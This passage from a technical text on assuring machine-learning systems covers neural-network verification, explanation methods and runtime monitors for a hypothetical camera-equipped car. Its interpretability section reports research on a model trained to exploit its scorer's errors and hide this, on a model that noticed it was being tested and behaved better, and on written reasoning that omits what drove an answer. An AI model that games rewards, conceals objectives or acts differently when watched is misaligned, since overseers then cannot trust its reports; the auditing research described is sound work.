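A verifier needs a formula for the inputs and another for the property. ACAS Xu suits the method because its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so "near and approaching from the left" can be written as five ranges. A Collins Aerospace network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor data also suits it. One of the properties checked for this network is monotonicity, which requires the estimate to move in the expected direction as certain inputs rise. Seven tools settled all 62 of the network's verification problems.

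No such formula exists for "the image contains a pedestrian", and if someone could write one, the network would be largely unnecessary. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists both scale and the limited range of expressible properties as open challenges.

Researchers partly avoid the problem by using a second network to supply the images. In one set of competition problems, a *generator* uses the distance to a vehicle ahead, and four numbers that control the surroundings, to draw the scene. Another network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the true value for all generator inputs within a small range. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving eight and finding counterexamples for 12.

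For the camera car, the property could be that *the network draws a box in every image the generator produces of a person 21 to 25 metres away*. A proof of this property covers only images the generator can produce, although the wording is close to the original requirement. A generator trained on summer drives may never produce an image of a person in glare. It may also produce an empty street where the image should show a person at 23 metres. Engineers would have to test how well the generated images match real ones, much as they compare a simulator with the road.

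They can also prove relations that don't refer to pedestrians. The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, lets engineers describe two runs of the same network in one property, so they could state the mirror-image rule for every image in a set, not just the images they test. A proof of that rule would still show only that the network is consistent.

### A ball is much smaller than the road

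The operational design domain of the camera car includes dusk, drizzle and every street the car may use. A ball around one test image covers only the variation that slight changes to each pixel can produce. Low sun can change a pixel's brightness by a hundred steps, while a typical proof allows a change of one or two.

A competition set of 100 problems on camera movement shows how large the difference is. The best tools proved 93 of them. Ladner and colleagues give $10^{-5}$ metres, a hundredth of a millimetre, as an example of the movements covered. A car carrying the camera at 50 km/h travels that distance in less than a millionth of a second. Each proof covers movement in both directions, so covering one metre of a single street where nothing else moves would take 50,000 proofs end to end.

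The movements have to be this small partly because of how the designers describe them. The designers record the darkest and brightest value of each pixel during the movement, and the verifier must then account for every combination of pixel values within those ranges. Most of these combinations are images that no camera could record, and the set of combinations grows quickly as the movement gets larger.

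A description with fewer free numbers covers more useful ground. The camera car's developers might require that a detected person stay detected when the image $x$ becomes up to 20% darker:

$$\text{the network detects the person in } (1 - t)\,x \quad \text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and } 0.2.$$

Only $t$ varies, so a verifier can cut its range into short pieces and bound each one separately. A competition problem set on handwritten digits takes a similar approach, using a generator that slants the digits. Six tools settled all 72 problems, 64 of them with proofs. Rain and glare are harder because someone must first accurately model how they change an image.

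All these proofs start from particular images. If the developers prove the darkness property for 4,900 of 5,000 test images, they can estimate that it holds for about 98% of such images, but they can't be certain that it holds for the next person the car meets. Like any test result, the estimate depends on how they collected the images. This difficulty can disappear when a network has only five inputs, because engineers can state a property for a whole region of flight, as they did for ACAS Xu.

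### When the proof and the chip disagree

Many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact real-number arithmetic, but the car's chip rounds the results. Even if a verifier proves that the score for a certain pedestrian never falls below the threshold of 0.5, rounding on the chip may push the score just below it.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that such failures can be produced in practice. Their method efficiently searches for inputs on which a network violates a robustness claim made by a complete verifier. They also constructed networks that cause an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that even verifiers regarded as sound compute bounds for the wrong model, the full-precision one instead of the deployed one.

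Engineers can leave a margin for rounding error, for example by proving that the score stays above 0.51 when it must stay above 0.5. They must then show separately that the total rounding error on the chip is below 0.01. That bound is plausible for a network with moderate weights, but very large weights can cause small terms to be lost in rounding, and the resulting error can exceed any margin.

Another solution is to verify exactly what the chip computes. If the developers convert the camera car's network to integers, the proof should be about the integer version. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge (2025)* names two tools for such networks, QEBVerif and Aster. The developers of PyRAT, which placed third in the 2026 competition, state that its results are sound for floating-point arithmetic when PyRAT runs on a CPU rather than a GPU.

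Rounding also makes it hard to judge a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted set, so one tool could prove a property and another could refute it, each with some justification. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the set, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets its points but can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on numerical details.

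Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner had one. A false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample or the designers already know the answer. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with the winner's 123. The designers had removed nearly all the problems with counterexamples from that set, so the result can't establish whether ACT was right. ACT had ten incorrect results on other problems.

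SobolBox samples a network's outputs and reports a property as proved if the sampled range contains no violation. Its developer describes this method as unsound, yet it got full marks on two sets, so an assessor who relied on the scores alone could mistake a good sampling test for a proof.

Two competition sets test whether verifiers give correct results. One turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, and the other hides counterexamples where the usual searches rarely find them. A more thorough solution is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a small, separate program can check it. An assessor then wouldn't need to trust the verifier's code. Katz and colleagues already had such proofs in mind in 2017, and the competition's organisers call them a longer-term goal. They would also help with tools like Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University had a language model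 write over two months. Vibecheck came second in the competition with no incorrect results.

### Proving things about the car as well as the network

The proofs about ACAS Xu show that the networks never give certain advisories in certain situations. They don't show that two aircraft avoid each other if the drone follows the advice, a question Katz and colleagues left to later work. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time (2024)* calls the first kind of problem *open-loop*. In a *closed-loop* problem, the network's output changes the physical world, which then changes the network's next input.

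One way to verify a closed loop is to follow it for a limited time. Suppose that a small network decides how hard the camera car brakes, given its speed and the distance to a person (the figures are illustrative). The car starts 30 to 31 metres away at 13 to 14 m/s, and the verifier finds that the network always brakes at 6 to 7 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the speed is between

$$13 - 0.7 = 12.3 \quad \text{and} \quad 14 - 0.6 = 13.4\ \text{m/s}.$$

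The distance is now between about 28.6 and 29.7 metres. The verifier repeats the calculation with these ranges as inputs. If the braking range stays the same, the spread of possible distances grows from 1 metre to about 3.6 metres in 1.5 seconds.

Much of this growth may come from the calculation itself, which allows the fastest and closest car to brake most gently at every step, although the real network may brake that car hardest. Interval bounds ignored the dependence between $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the same way, and the remedies are again to split the starting range or track how the quantities depend on each other. Following the loop step by step also proves nothing about what happens after the last step. To cover unlimited time, engineers can divide all possible states into a finite number of regions and work out which regions the system can reach from each.

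The 2024 paper applies closed-loop verification to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera and a network. Most earlier methods assume that the controller acts at fixed intervals, but this one assumes continuous control. An image generator replaces the camera, so the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The competition includes 60 open-loop problems based on this work, and nine tools settled all of them in 2026. A separate competition covers closed-loop problems, and four tools tackled its 12 benchmarks that year. As with the vehicle images, the taxiway proofs apply to a real airport only to the extent that the generated images resemble it.

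For the camera car, engineers could leave the detector out of the proof and state its contribution as an assumption. They would try to prove that *if the network reports a person at least 20.7 metres ahead and keeps reporting them, the car stops in time*. This involves only speeds, distances, the half-second wait for confirmation and the braking rule, which are much easier to put into formulas than images. Attempting the proof would also reveal hidden conditions, such as the braking rate. The figure of 20.7 metres assumes that the car slows at 7 m/s², but on a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², it needs about 26 metres. Rain is part of the operational design domain, so the proof would fail until the engineers lowered the speed limit in rain or required earlier detection. The corrected proof would show that the car stops in time whenever the assumption holds. The engineers would still have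 to test the system to estimate the probability that the assumption fails, which is the miss probability per encounter.

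## Explaining the model's decisions as safety evidence

The developers can't learn why the network misses someone from either the proof about the braking software or the tests of the network. If they knew that the network missed the woman in low sun because glare had erased the outline of her legs, they could look for other things that hide legs, such as long coats and parked cars. They could also judge whether a hood over the lens would help more than new training images.

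A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output, produced afterwards by a separate method. It is *faithful* if it reflects what the model actually computed, and *plausible* if it looks right to a person. An explanation can be one without the other. Suppose a network detects a pedestrian by reacting to the zebra crossing under her feet. A faithful heatmap would mark the crossing, which looks wrong but reveals a serious fault that a heatmap marking the pedestrian would hide. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, warn that doctors can easily confuse the two, because a heatmap may overlap with a tumour without reflecting the evidence the model used.

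### Heatmaps

A *saliency map* is a heatmap marking the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for the output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how quickly the network's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. *Integrated gradients* adds up these gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative gradients as they are passed back through the layers. *Grad-CAM* works at a late layer whose nodes still correspond to regions of the image, so its maps are coarser.

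All of these methods try to identify which parts of this image affect this score. If the map marks the woman's coat, the developers still don't know whether its colour, outline or position made the difference, and they learn nothing about the next image.

### Dividing a prediction between two features

*SHAP*, another common method, gives each input feature a number for its share of the output. It approximates *Shapley values*, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose that analysts have fitted a small model to the camera car's test results, and that it predicts these miss rates (the figures are invented):

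| | Normal contrast | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|
| **High sun** | 1% | 9% |
| **Low sun** | 3% | 21% |

The woman crossed in low sun, and the contrast in the image was low, so the model predicts 21%. That is 20 percentage points above the 1% for good conditions. To share out the 20 points, the analysts add the two conditions one at a time, in both possible orders. Low sun adds 2 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second. Low contrast adds 8 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second. The Shapley values are the averages:

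$$\phi_{\text{sun}} = \frac{2 + 12}{2} = 7, \qquad \phi_{\text{contrast}} = \frac{8 + 18}{2} = 13.$$

They add up to 20, as they always must, and they put contrast first and sun second.

Suppose an engineer proposes a hood that keeps the sun off the lens. If the low sun caused the low contrast, the hood would remove both conditions and the miss rate would fall from 21% to 1%. If mist caused the low contrast, the hood would remove only the sun's effect and the rate would fall to 9%. The hood would reduce the miss rate by 20 percentage points in the first case and 12 in the second, but the sun's Shapley value is 7 in both. SHAP uses only the table of miss rates, which is the same in both cases, so its ranked list can't show whether the sun caused the low contrast.

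The calculation is also less reliable when features are correlated. If low sun nearly always reduces the contrast, the analysts have almost no images with low sun and normal contrast, so the 3% in the table is mostly a guess, but it still affects both Shapley values. In its checklist for reporting such results, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that analysts disclose this problem.

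### Maps from a network that has learned nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two simple tests of whether a saliency map depends on the model at all. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compares the map after each step with the original. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a faithful map should change a great deal.

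Randomising the model's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, but those from guided backpropagation and a variant of Grad-CAM built on it stayed practically the same even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer resembled the original. The outline remained because the method multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, which makes the picture itself visible in the map.

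For the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. An edge detector, which uses no network or training, produces very similar pictures. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed both tests.

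Later researchers questioned how much a failure means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation marked the right object and produced different maps for a random network, so it passed, as did plain gradients. Binder and colleagues criticised the first test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). According to the summary in *Playing the network backward* (2026), they found that two maps can remain similar because some of the image's structure survives when the weights are randomised from the top down.

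Because of these objections, a failure counts less against a method, but a pass is no stronger as evidence for it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the first test as a condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. A map that changes with the weights depends on the network in some way, but it may still mark the wrong pixels.

### Removing what the map marks

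A more direct test is to remove the marked parts and see whether the output changes. In a *deletion test*, researchers cover the image patch by patch, starting with those the map ranks highest, and record the network's confidence at each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so the average over all steps should be low. An *insertion test* starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order.

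Poolpol and colleagues applied both tests to a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They compared seven ways of making maps on 116 scans. They removed patches either by painting them a fixed shade or by blocking the network from using them.

The method of removing patches greatly affected the results. Painting them black gave an average confidence of 0.347 when Grad-CAM set the order of removal and 0.355 when the order was random, so the best maps looked hardly better than chance. Blocking the patches instead gave 0.336 and 0.512. The black was darker than anything in the test scans, and the network probably lost confidence because the scans had become so strange, regardless of which patches were missing.

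The results of Poolpol and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how one removes patches. The same two methods, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, came top under all four kinds of removal, and the differences between them were smaller than the uncertainty. The network was also right on only 57% of the scans. An assessor can conclude little from a single faithfulness score without a description of the test and the score for random order.

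### Counterfactuals and named concepts

A *counterfactual explanation* is an input similar to the original that gives a different output. For example, a network that missed a woman in one image might detect her in a copy where her coat is 15% lighter. The explanation's faithfulness is easy to check by running the network on the altered image. It shows a safety engineer how close the original case was to the decision boundary and suggests conditions to test.

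Many different changes may produce a detection, though, and the method's rules determine which one it reports. If the rules allow any tiny change to the pixels, the result will often be an adversarial example, from which the engineer learns nothing about coats. The developers therefore have to restrict the search to changes that could occur on a road. A counterfactual about one woman's coat also doesn't show that dark coats cause most of the misses.

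*Concept-based methods* start from an idea that people already have a word for. A well-known example is "testing with concept activation vectors", which Been Kim and colleagues at Google published in 2018. To apply it to the camera car, the developers would collect some street images with glare and some without, and find the direction in which the activity of one layer differs between the two groups. They would then calculate whether a small shift in that direction raises or lowers the score for each pedestrian. If it lowers the score for 90% of them (an illustrative figure), the network is sensitive to glare. To guard against chance, they would repeat the procedure with randomly chosen groups of images and check that the result disappears.

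Testing how a concept such as glare affects the network's decisions can support a claim such as "the network has a general weakness in glare" better than many heatmaps can. But the developers must think of glare first, and the direction in the network's activations learned from their examples may partly represent something else, such as evening light.

### Evidence that contains a cause

Many safety clauses require evidence of causes, and *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) examines which explanation methods can express a cause at all. It derives 19 criteria for evidence, covering seven stages of a system's life, from four publications on road vehicles and machine learning: ISO 26262, ISO 21448, the newer ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, and AMLAS, guidance from the University of York. One criterion for hazard identification is that the explanation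 method's output contains a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour.

They then scored six classes of method on each criterion. A method satisfies a criterion (2 points) if its type of output inherently contains the required information, partly satisfies it (1 point) if the output only implies that information, and fails (0 points) if the output can't contain it. SHAP fails the directed-path criterion however well someone applies it, because its output can't contain a directed path, as the lens hood example illustrates.

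| Method class | Satisfied | Partly | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasoning by the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A *structural causal model* is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a rule for calculating each effect. It lets an analyst distinguish two questions: how often the network misses people when the sun is low, and how often it would miss them if somebody changed only the sun's height. The answers differ if, say, more people wear dark coats in the months when the sun is low. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, on whose work the scoring relies, places the two questions on different rungs of his "ladder of causation", and statistics about the first can't by themselves answer the second.

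For each stage, Priyadershi and colleagues subtracted the best score of a non-causal method from the best score of a causal one, and divided by the maximum possible score. At hazard identification, the structural causal model gets all 8 points and the counterfactual gets 3, so the gap is

$$\frac{8 - 3}{8} = 62.5\%.$$

They call causal methods necessary where the gap is at least 30%, as it was for hazard identification, incident investigation (50%) and data management (50%). The two groups tied for safety requirements, verification and runtime monitoring, and written reasoning scored higher for model development. The verdicts are the same at any threshold up to 50%, and at the 30% threshold, lowering any single score by one step doesn't change them.

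That stability supports the arithmetic but not the reading of the standards behind it. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that they took "causal" in Pearl's strict sense, and that other readings would favour no particular method. A criterion that requires a directed path nearly describes a causal diagram, so the diagram was bound to pass, even with wrong arrows. The researchers also did all the scoring themselves, and all of them work for NVIDIA, which develops driving systems. They plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring and have promised to downgrade any verdict that the raters contest.

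"Necessary" is also too strong because an analyst wrote the low-sun scenario in the hazard analysis without any explanation method. In that scenario, glare leads to an empty record, which leads to a missing brake command. Engineers can test such a path by changing one condition at a time.

### Seven disturbances in 1,996 drives

Priyadershi and colleagues also tried three of the six classes on a real driving model, which takes camera images, plans a path and generates a short reason for its action. They used recordings of 1,996 drives and disturbed each in seven ways (brightness, darkness, image noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor) at several strengths. Including the undisturbed originals, this made 79,840 cases.

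The researchers used a computer to fit a causal diagram to the data. Brightness, darkness and noise had a path to the planned route in all ten repetitions, but the other four disturbances did not appear in any of them. With a less strict statistical threshold, fog appeared too. Rain, motion blur and the blocked sensor still did not, although they measurably changed the planned route. The researchers attribute this to the statistical test, which worked poorly on columns of data that were at least 92% zeros. An assessor who relied on the first diagram would wrongly conclude that rain doesn't affect the planned route.

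The results for diagnosis were worse. A program that had to work out the root cause from the signals further down the chain was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the most common answer (30.8%).

Simply comparing each disturbed drive with its original revealed all seven effects. This comparison was an experiment, because Priyadershi and colleagues imposed the disturbances themselves on otherwise identical drives. Experiments are the usual way to establish a cause, so the comparison is stronger evidence than their term "correlational screen" suggests. It doesn't show the steps between rain and a wrong route, but it identified dangerous conditions better than the fitted diagram did.

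SHAP was also of some use as a screen. In failures where the model's written reason had not changed, it ranked the active disturbance among the top five features 52.9% of the time. All three methods went wrong in one of these failures, in which the car was approaching a stop signal slowly in an artificially brightened scene and the planned route deviated by 32 metres. SHAP ranked the brightness eighth, the diagram's learned signal pointed to a symptom further down the chain, and the written reason did not change.

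The trial covered one model and one dataset, and the researchers scored the other three classes only on paper. They describe the agreement between their predictions and the outputs as a sanity check. The two could hardly have disagreed, because a method designed to produce rankings will produce one. The researchers consider the main open problem to be how to check whether a causal explanation is correct.

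### Reading the mechanism

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that aims to identify the internal computations that produce a network's outputs. If it worked fully, an assessor could find the part of the network that detects people and check it, which opacity now prevents. Most of the recent work concerns language models.

Single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to express a layer's activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Many of these items, called *features*, correspond to something people recognise, such as a place or a kind of programming error. To check what a feature does, researchers amplify or suppress it while the model runs and observe how the output changes. This gives stronger evidence than a heatmap because it intervenes on the model.

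Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended the idea in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by tracing how features influence one another as the model goes from a question to its answer. They reported that their diagrams of these influences gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear classifiers were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and gave the autoencoders lower priority.

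An October 2026 paper, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tests whether SHAP can identify which features matter. The researchers compared SHAP values for 116 features with the effect of amplifying or suppressing each one. For a linear classifier, the rank correlation was 0.26 for the size of the effect, which they call moderate, and close to zero for its direction (whether a feature raises or lowers the output). The classifier's own weights did better on direction, at 0.41. In this case, SHAP would give an engineer a weak indication of which features to examine and almost no indication of which way to adjust them.

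In the best-documented case of such methods finding a fault that questioning missed, researchers had planted the fault. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Because the successful teams searched the training data too, their success can't be attributed to sparse autoencoders alone.

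Anthropic's 2025 safety report on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a case in which no fault had been planted. The model often detected that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal features associated with this detection, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better than it was. This is useful evidence about the tests, but it isn't a readable account of the model. A pedestrian detector is hard to explain for a different reason, because many of its features may be textures and edges that have no name.

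### The reasons a language model writes

An assessor cannot assume that the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers describes the calculation behind the answer, because the model produces that reasoning in the same way as any other text. When Lindsey and colleagues examined how a model added 36 and 59, they found one pathway that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described carrying the one, the method taught at school.

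In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They added hints to questions, such as a note suggesting an answer, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint in cases where it changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Those models are now old, and the rates may be different for newer ones, but the results show that reasoning that looks honest can leave out the deciding factor.

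The results for the driving model are similar. In the quarter of disturbed drives that deviated most from the original route, some part of the written reason changed in 48.4% of cases. Priyadershi and colleagues reasonably treat such a change as a partial warning signal. Unchanged reasoning is not a sign of safety, however, because the reasoning stayed the same in about half of the drives that deviated most.

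Written reasoning is therefore more useful for identifying a possible hazard than for ruling one out. An engineer should investigate if a model writes that it intends to ignore a stop signal, but someone still has to check a statement that the road is clear against the road itself.

### Does a safe system need an explanation?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks post-hoc explanation is the wrong remedy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched the model on every input would be the model itself, so a post-hoc explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the user doesn't know which. She recommends models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few separate effects, because the model is then its own accurate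 explanation.

Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool that American courts use. Her argument is persuasive for tables of meaningful quantities, but accurate readable models are much harder to build for images, where the inputs are pixels and nobody can write rules about them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a partly readable image model that attributes its output to separate patches of the image. Its attribution maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised its weights. A person can see which patches counted, but not what the network responded to within them.

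*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), by the philosopher Alex John London, argues that careful measurement of accuracy and reliability justifies using a system, and that requiring explanations may exclude the most accurate one. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it worked. Medical theories about mechanisms have also often been wrong.

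The strength of each side's argument depends on the safety task. London is right when the task is to show that the camera car's network misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000. Testers need about 3,000 representative encounters without a miss to show this, and heatmaps cannot replace any of them.

A readable model can reveal a flaw that testing misses because the test data share it. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe an example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable model trained on the same records contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma patients with pneumonia had died less often because hospitals treated them intensively, so a model that sent them home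 would have endangered them.

More tests on similar records would have confirmed the rule, since it was true of those records. The researchers noticed the problem because someone with medical knowledge could read the rule. They decided against using the neural network, which might have learned the same pattern without anyone being able to see it. On London's argument, the remedy is to test the model under the conditions of its actual use. But someone must first suspect that those conditions differ from those in the records, and in this case the suspicion came from reading the model.

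The developers of the camera car could get part of this advantage by training a simple, readable model to predict from the recorded conditions which encounters the network will miss. If the model contained the rule "misses are rarer near schools", they would have a reason to look at how the team collected the images near schools. The rule would describe the test results, not the network's computation, and they would have to check it with new images.

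### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Explanations could also make a system safer by helping its user reject a wrong output. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a large experiment on this, with discouraging results. In the experiment, 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing trouble from written cases and chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when they also saw an explanatory heatmap.

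Some clinicians received advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in the very old. The model's heatmaps marked irrelevant parts of the X-ray, so an alert clinician could have noticed the fault. But the heatmaps had little or no measurable effect as a safeguard against the biased model. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points without them and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment used short written cases, and the clinicians had little training in such explanations, so better preparation might help.

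This matters for proposals to put explanations into clinical safety documents. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, observes that the two standards for health software in England, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require a hazard log and a safety case but don't define what an explanation of an AI system should contribute to them. He proposes five checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Document | Evidence from explanations |
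|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Hazard log | Which features the model depends on overall, and signs of bias |
| Verification | Risk management file | Explanations of single cases, compared with clinical expectations |
| Clinical evaluation | Evaluation report | Heatmaps or written reasons that clinicians have tried out |
| Risk control | Safety case | A summary that links the findings to the safety argument |
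| Monitoring in use | Surveillance plan | Whether the explanations drift over time |

The proposal adds no new documents, which is a practical advantage. The last checkpoint also uses a weak tool sensibly. If the average SHAP values of a sepsis alarm change from one month to the next, something about the patients or the data has probably changed, whether or not the values faithfully explain each prediction.

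The first two checkpoints are riskier. A hazard log has to include causes, which a ranking of features doesn't contain. Comparing single explanations with clinical expectations tests only whether the explanations are plausible, so a clinician may approve a plausible heatmap from a model that ignores the marked region. Gigiu illustrates the scheme with a simulated sepsis system, and nobody has yet shown that the scheme reveals hazards that the existing process misses. He also cites research in which explanations raise clinicians' confidence, but more confidence would have been harmful in the experiment with the biased model.

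### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA avoids some of these difficulties by dividing explainability into two kinds, according to who needs the explanation. *Development and post-operational explainability* is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want detail and have time to study it. *Operational explainability* is for pilots, air traffic controllers and other users, who need a short explanation that fits the task.

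For the first group, applicants must identify who needs explanations and why, then choose and document suitable methods. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. EASA gives saliency maps and images that strongly activate parts of the network as examples of possible methods. It also treats explanation as secondary to learning assurance, because it considers explainability impractical without confidence in the model's performance.

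Investigators also need the system to store enough data for them to reconstruct its inputs, outputs and interactions with the user in the right order. After the Tempe crash, the logged classifications and predicted paths let investigators explain why the car failed to brake without knowing why its software had taken the woman for a vehicle. Logging the outputs that pass between components takes few resources, and the log is faithful because it records what the components sent.

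Whether users need explanations depends on their role. In EASA's view, a system that merely improves a display needs no special explanations, but one that recommends a diversion airport does, because the pilot has to judge the recommendation. A system that flies with no human user needs no explanations for users. When users do need explanations, designers must decide how much detail to give and when. A long explanation takes attention, and EASA accepts that the user may gain nothing from a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation. The user then has to rely on what they learned in training about how the system behaves.

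EASA also requires applicants to ensure that each explanation is valid. The 2024 paper makes detailed suggestions about wording, timing and level of detail, but none about how to demonstrate validity. The results on heatmaps and written reasoning suggest that validity is the hardest requirement to meet. An unfaithful explanation that is clear and timely could be worse than none, because it would persuade the pilot to accept a bad recommendation.

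The split has lasted as the guidance has grown. In June, EASA (2026) opened for comment a proposed third issue, which extends the framework to advanced automation in which the user may be remote or absent. At a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) described the principle as a level of explanation that fits the safety and operational context. In the same paper, EASA warned that placing a human in the loop is not enough.

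Nearly all the useful explanations of the camera car's decisions are for developers and investigators. The driver should know beforehand that the function switches off in strong glare, and the dashboard should show when it has. Once a person steps into the road, the driver has no time to read an explanation and decide whether to believe it.

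## Limiting the harm from model errors during operation

When someone steps into the road and the driver has no time to react, only the car's own equipment can prevent a collision. Developers expect the network that detects pedestrians to miss some people, but they can't list in advance the images it will fail on. They can leave the network unproven and rely on a simpler system for safety, an approach called *runtime assurance*. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes it for aircraft because developers can't rule out unintended functions in a network beforehand. A *runtime monitor* checks a model's inputs, outputs or effects during operation and triggers a safe response if it finds a problem.

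### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that does the job well but needs no guarantees, a high-assurance controller that keeps the system safe with some loss of performance, and a decision module that switches between them.

Suppose that a more automated version of the camera car has a second network, which sets the speed. The car is approaching a parked lorry whose position it has from a reliable source. Ten times a second, the following happens:

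1. The network proposes an acceleration.
2. The decision module calculates the car's position and speed at the next check if it follows the proposal, and whether full braking from there would stop it before the lorry.
3. If so, the module passes the command on. If not, the fallback controller brakes.

The fallback doesn't have to perform the network's task, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. For example, the fallback may only be able to stop the car, even if the network has learned to merge smoothly into traffic. This makes the fallback much easier to verify. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) add that engineers don't have to repeat this verification when they change the main controller. Retraining the network is therefore much less of a problem, because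 the proof doesn't depend on the network's weights. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, since a bad one would trigger the fallback constantly.

### Switching while the car can still stop

A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish the states that obey the safety rule from the smaller set in which the car can keep obeying it. A state is *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the system safe from that state onward. The decision module has to switch to the fallback while the state is still recoverable.

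At 50 km/h, the camera car needs 13.8 metres to brake. If the module switched at exactly that distance, it could be too late, because the car keeps moving between checks. Suppose that the network accelerates at 3 m/s² for the tenth of a second until the next check. The car covers 1.4 metres and reaches 14.2 m/s, so the module must switch at

$$1.4 + \frac{14.2^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 15.8\ \text{m}.$$

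*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common shortcut of shrinking the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how much time passes between the module's checks.

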